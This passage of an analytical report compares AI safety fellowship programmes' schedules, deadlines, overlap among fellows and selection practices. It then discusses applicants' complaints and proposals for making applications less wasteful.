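| MATS, winter 2027 | 6 September 2026 | 19 January to 10 April |

Some dates come from secondhand notices. Nawab (2026) advertised LASR Labs' summer round to a mailing list for women in machine learning, and Riggs and Robertson (2025), in *LASR Labs applications open*, gave the deadline for the previous one. The exact dates for Astra's autumn cohort come from Granted AI, a grant-search site that copied Constellation's call. Astra's dates match those of OpenAI's fellowship, which also has fellows at Constellation.

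A person can do only one of MATS, ERA and LASR Labs between January and April 2027, since the three overlap almost completely. Astra's autumn fellows can't do any of them, because Astra ends on 5 February. In summer 2026, MATS, Pivotal, ERA and LASR Labs all ran in late July and August.

Programmes in neighbouring seasons are easier to combine. A Pivotal fellow who finished on 28 August could start at Astra or MATS in September. An ERA fellow could too, but ERA ended on a Friday and Astra began the following Monday, leaving only a weekend to move from Cambridge to Berkeley. LASR Labs' summer programme ran until mid-October, so its fellows had to wait for programmes starting in January.

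The application deadlines made it harder to do a summer fellowship and then an autumn one than the programme dates suggest. Pivotal's summer round and Astra's autumn round closed on the same day, and MATS's autumn round closed before Pivotal's or ERA's summer fellows had started. Anyone who wanted to do both had to apply for the autumn fellowship before starting the summer one, so their application could not include their summer work. The September 2026 deadlines were better for people who wanted to build on a summer project, because Pivotal's fellows had already finished and ERA's were about to.

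ERA says it reviews applications as they arrive and makes offers as soon as it finds suitable people, while LASR Labs planned to make its winter 2027 offers in November. An applicant with an early offer from ERA may therefore have to accept or refuse it before hearing from LASR Labs. This gives ERA an advantage over slower programmes, but the size of the advantage depends on how long ERA gives applicants to decide.

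In its call for applications, LASR Labs lists MATS, PIBBSS, Pivotal and ERA as similar programmes and says it expects all of them to be useful to applicants. But programmes also pay to find applicants. Pivotal, for example, offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts. MATS made 126 offers for about 120 places in summer 2026, which suggests that few people turned it down, although it may have filled some places from its waiting list.

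### Clay's dataset of 647 fellows

In summer 2025, Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes to find out how often people take part in more than one. The programmes were MATS, ERA, Pivotal, GovAI, PIBBSS, Talos Network, which works on European AI policy, Tarbell, which trains journalists, Apart Labs, and the fellowship of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

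He found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before and 72 (11.1%) had done one after, so 13 must have done both.

| Programme | Fellows | Any other fellowship | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
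| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA's fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true of MATS fellows. Clay inferred that ERA feeds other programmes, which surprised him because he considered it as competitive as most of them. One reader who had applied to several programmes thought MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA, Pivotal or Talos.

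The largest overlaps were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. MATS also shared nine people with AI Safety Camp, seven with ARENA, six with ERA and four with Talos. GovAI shared nine with IAPS, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal, while Apart Labs and SPAR shared five. On the technical side, people mostly moved between MATS and cheaper or shorter programmes that prepare people for research. On the governance side, they moved between fellowships that would consider similar applicants.

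The nine programmes do not include Astra and LASR Labs, which yeedrag was choosing between. Clay counted current fellows, who had not yet had a chance to do anything afterwards, so the "after" column is too low. He judged the profiles by himself, and nobody has checked his work. His figures are also not entirely consistent. The nine rows add up to 665 people, presumably because some appear under two programmes. GovAI and IAPS share nine people, yet only four of the 12 IAPS fellows are listed as having another fellowship, so his list of IAPS fellows is probably incomplete.

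He also counted SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, although none of them is a full-time research fellowship. They have 29 links with MATS, so much of the apparent movement between rivals is people preparing for MATS. MATS fellows who can extend their stay by six to twelve months also have less reason to look for a second programme, which may partly explain why only 6.9% went on to one.

The dataset is better evidence that people do fellowships in sequence than that programmes compete for applicants, because a profile lists the fellowships a person completed but not the offers they declined. For example, yeedrag would appear as someone who did Astra, with no mention of ERA. Programmes can compete for applicants and still be done in sequence. ERA and MATS compete for a person who wants a place this January, but a fellow who chose ERA may still apply to MATS next year.

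Newer evidence suggests that the order is less fixed than Clay's figures imply. In ERA's short biographies of its 24 summer 2026 fellows, at least five (21%) mention an earlier programme of the kinds Clay counted, about twice the rate in his data. Jazon Szabo, who has a PhD, had already completed LASR Labs and MATS. Others had done Talos, ARENA, SPAR or MARS.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows needed another fellowship. A reader replied that a second fellowship might be fine, since some people need three months of money and mentorship to change careers and others need six. A second fellowship is reasonable when it teaches something new or brings a different mentor, but less so when a fellow takes another ten weeks mainly because no job is open. The dataset doesn't distinguish these cases.

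Doing more programmes is not a reliable way into MATS. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether mentors were more likely to rank applicants who reported more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes. When a ranked applicant was compared with an unranked one, the count of activities favoured the ranked applicant 52.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The count gives a good research project the same weight as a weekend of reading, so this result doesn't show that experience is useless. A score for how well applicants understood the relative importance of AI risks did better, at 64.6%.

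### What applicants object to

The most common complaint is lost time. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that its general form would take one to two hours. At that rate, 2,203 applicants spent between about 2,200 and 4,400 hours on the first form, or 17 to 35 hours for each offer MATS made. The later stages took much longer per person, though fewer people reached them. Uncertainty adds to the burden. One applicant asked under Constellation's call for the autumn 2026 cohort whether anyone had heard back after the coding test, to find out if silence meant rejection.

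Programmes sometimes make rejection worse through carelessness. MARS sent yeedrag a rejection email that showed the addresses of everyone it had rejected in that round. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, mistakenly invited every applicant to the second stage of selection for its internship, then rejected most of them an hour later.

Another complaint, made in *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, is that entry-level places are practically out of reach for entry-level people. The post is by someone who began a full-time career change in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly on applications. A commenter elsewhere said that the Future Impact Group, a part-time research programme, was accessible to beginners in 2023 but was accepting fewer than 2% of applicants by the time of the comment.

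MATS's data support this complaint more than MATS admits. It says its applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified, but between summer 2024 and winter 2026 the share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%, and the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. MATS seems to base its claim on summer 2026, when the doctoral share apparently fell to 8%. However, the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, and many of the missing quarter may have doctorates.

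References favour insiders too. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked with selection, and Constellation encourages applicants to name a referee from its own network. This is sensible, because mentors can trust a colleague's judgement more easily than a stranger's, but it disadvantages people who have never met anyone in the field, whom the fellowships say they want to recruit.

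One reader suggested that ERA, LASR Labs and Anthropic should openly recruit experienced researchers and that SPAR should keep its places for newcomers. The reader had seen SPAR accept people with several safety publications, who took mentors' time from people who needed it more. This division would spare people from applying where they had no chance. But each programme would have to decide who counts as a beginner, and LASR Labs has accepted both undergraduates and engineers with a decade at Google.

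Clay complains more broadly that the whole system is built for researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety and only three for people who did not want to do research, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism rated leadership, policy expertise and media skills above research. Clay himself had spent six months applying to fellowships without success.

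Clay's argument depends on people being better at some kinds of work than others. A research fellowship that takes the top 5% of researchers rejects someone at the 94th percentile, who might be at the 99th percentile as an advocate or an organiser. That person may conclude that there is no place for them, or keep trying to become a researcher. Meanwhile, employers fill management jobs with former fellows, whose research training makes them look committed to the cause. He imagined an experienced technology manager losing a job to a researcher who had been through MATS.

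A reader who had hired many people for technical teams said they would choose the researcher, because they could teach a good researcher to manage people but couldn't teach a manager enough of the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical staff who all dropped out. These replies are persuasive for managers of research teams, but they don't address Clay's point about advocacy, journalism or running an office, where a manager rarely needs to judge a machine learning experiment.

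The reader who would choose the researcher also questioned Clay's use of the survey, arguing that leadership and policy expertise are not the same as management and communications, and that much effort already goes into training people for policy work. Clay rated his confidence in the main claims as medium, after about 30 hours of research. MATS has since opened its track for founders and field-builders, which addresses part of the complaint, though applicants to that track also go through a research fellowship's selection process.

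### Could the programmes waste less of applicants' time?

Sharing assessments is the simplest remedy, and MATS and Astra have already tried it. It saved yeedrag a two-hour test and spared two referees a second request. A common application form would have saved at most another seven hours, since the four programmes' forms took 11 hours in total and the longest took four. Most of the 45 hours went on work for particular streams or mentors, which is harder to share. According to MATS, interpretability mentors put more weight on mathematics and research skills, while AI control mentors put more on software engineering and soft skills.

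MATS's analysis also recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, so if the programmes shared that test, they might be sharing the part of the process that least predicts good research. Astra's five-hour research assessment looks like a better test to share, because it is close to the work itself and a strong result could count at several programmes. However, nobody has published evidence that it predicts mentors' ratings any better, and with a single shared test, one bad day could lead every programme to reject an applicant.

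Pivotal has already shortened its main form. It keeps each mentor's section to 15 to 30 minutes and asks only shortlisted applicants for a video interview, work task and personal interview. Readers of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* wanted programmes to go further and start with a form that takes less than 15 minutes and doesn't ask for a CV. They also wanted programmes to be honest about applicants' odds, including whether they had ever accepted someone without the preferred qualifications. Programmes could publish acceptance rates by type of applicant with almost no effort.

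Rejection letters could also be more useful. One rejected applicant collected letters from more than 20 organisations. Nearly all of the organisations advised people to apply again, and almost half recommended courses by BlueDot Impact. This advice helps newcomers, but not someone who has finished every BlueDot course or who applied in the wrong subject. The applicant praised ML4Good, a training programme with seven versions of its letter, as well as MATS and Constellation. An applicant who reached the third round at MATS received long, specific feedback, much of it written by a language model.

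The collector also suggested that programmes refer applicants who narrowly miss a place to one another. Application dates would sometimes allow this. MATS planned to decide its summer 2026 places between mid-March and early April, and Pivotal and Astra accepted applications until 3 May. MATS could have asked the 63 people on its waiting list for permission to pass on their names. Those people had already convinced at least one mentor, which is better evidence than a new application form could provide. The receiving programme would have to trust MATS's judgement, and everyone involved would have to agree to share the data. Someone is reportedly building a shared database of applicants.

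*Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises people to bypass applications by choosing a risk they want to reduce, finding who is already working on it, and writing to them with a specific offer of help. Part of yeedrag's experience supports this. SPAR rejected yeedrag from every project, but two mentors were surprised by the rejection and got in touch, and yeedrag took part after raising it with Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR. This worked because the mentors had already interviewed yeedrag. If every rejected applicant wrote to mentors cold, mentors would have to do the sorting that programmes now do for them.

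Working unpaid while looking for an opening also requires savings. The post lists a financial safety net among the conditions for following its advice, and several readers stressed this. One said that people with children or large debts had felt pressure to leave paid work to prove their commitment. Others suggested starting with four to eight hours a week alongside a job. When someone proposed linking to the post in rejection letters, another reader objected that a programme would seem to be telling people to do the work for free after refusing to fund them.

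An incoming MATS fellow proposed research bounties to get around the shortage of mentors. An organisation would publish a question and pay whoever answered it. A MATS mentor doubted that this would save time, because checking answers is slow and few important questions are precise enough to price. The mentor expected an hour spent on MATS fellows to produce more research than an hour spent on bounties. An aspiring researcher pointed out that a bounty pays only after the work is done, so someone who needs to cover nine months of rent could not take the risk. A fellowship pays from the start, which is one reason so many people apply for the same few places.
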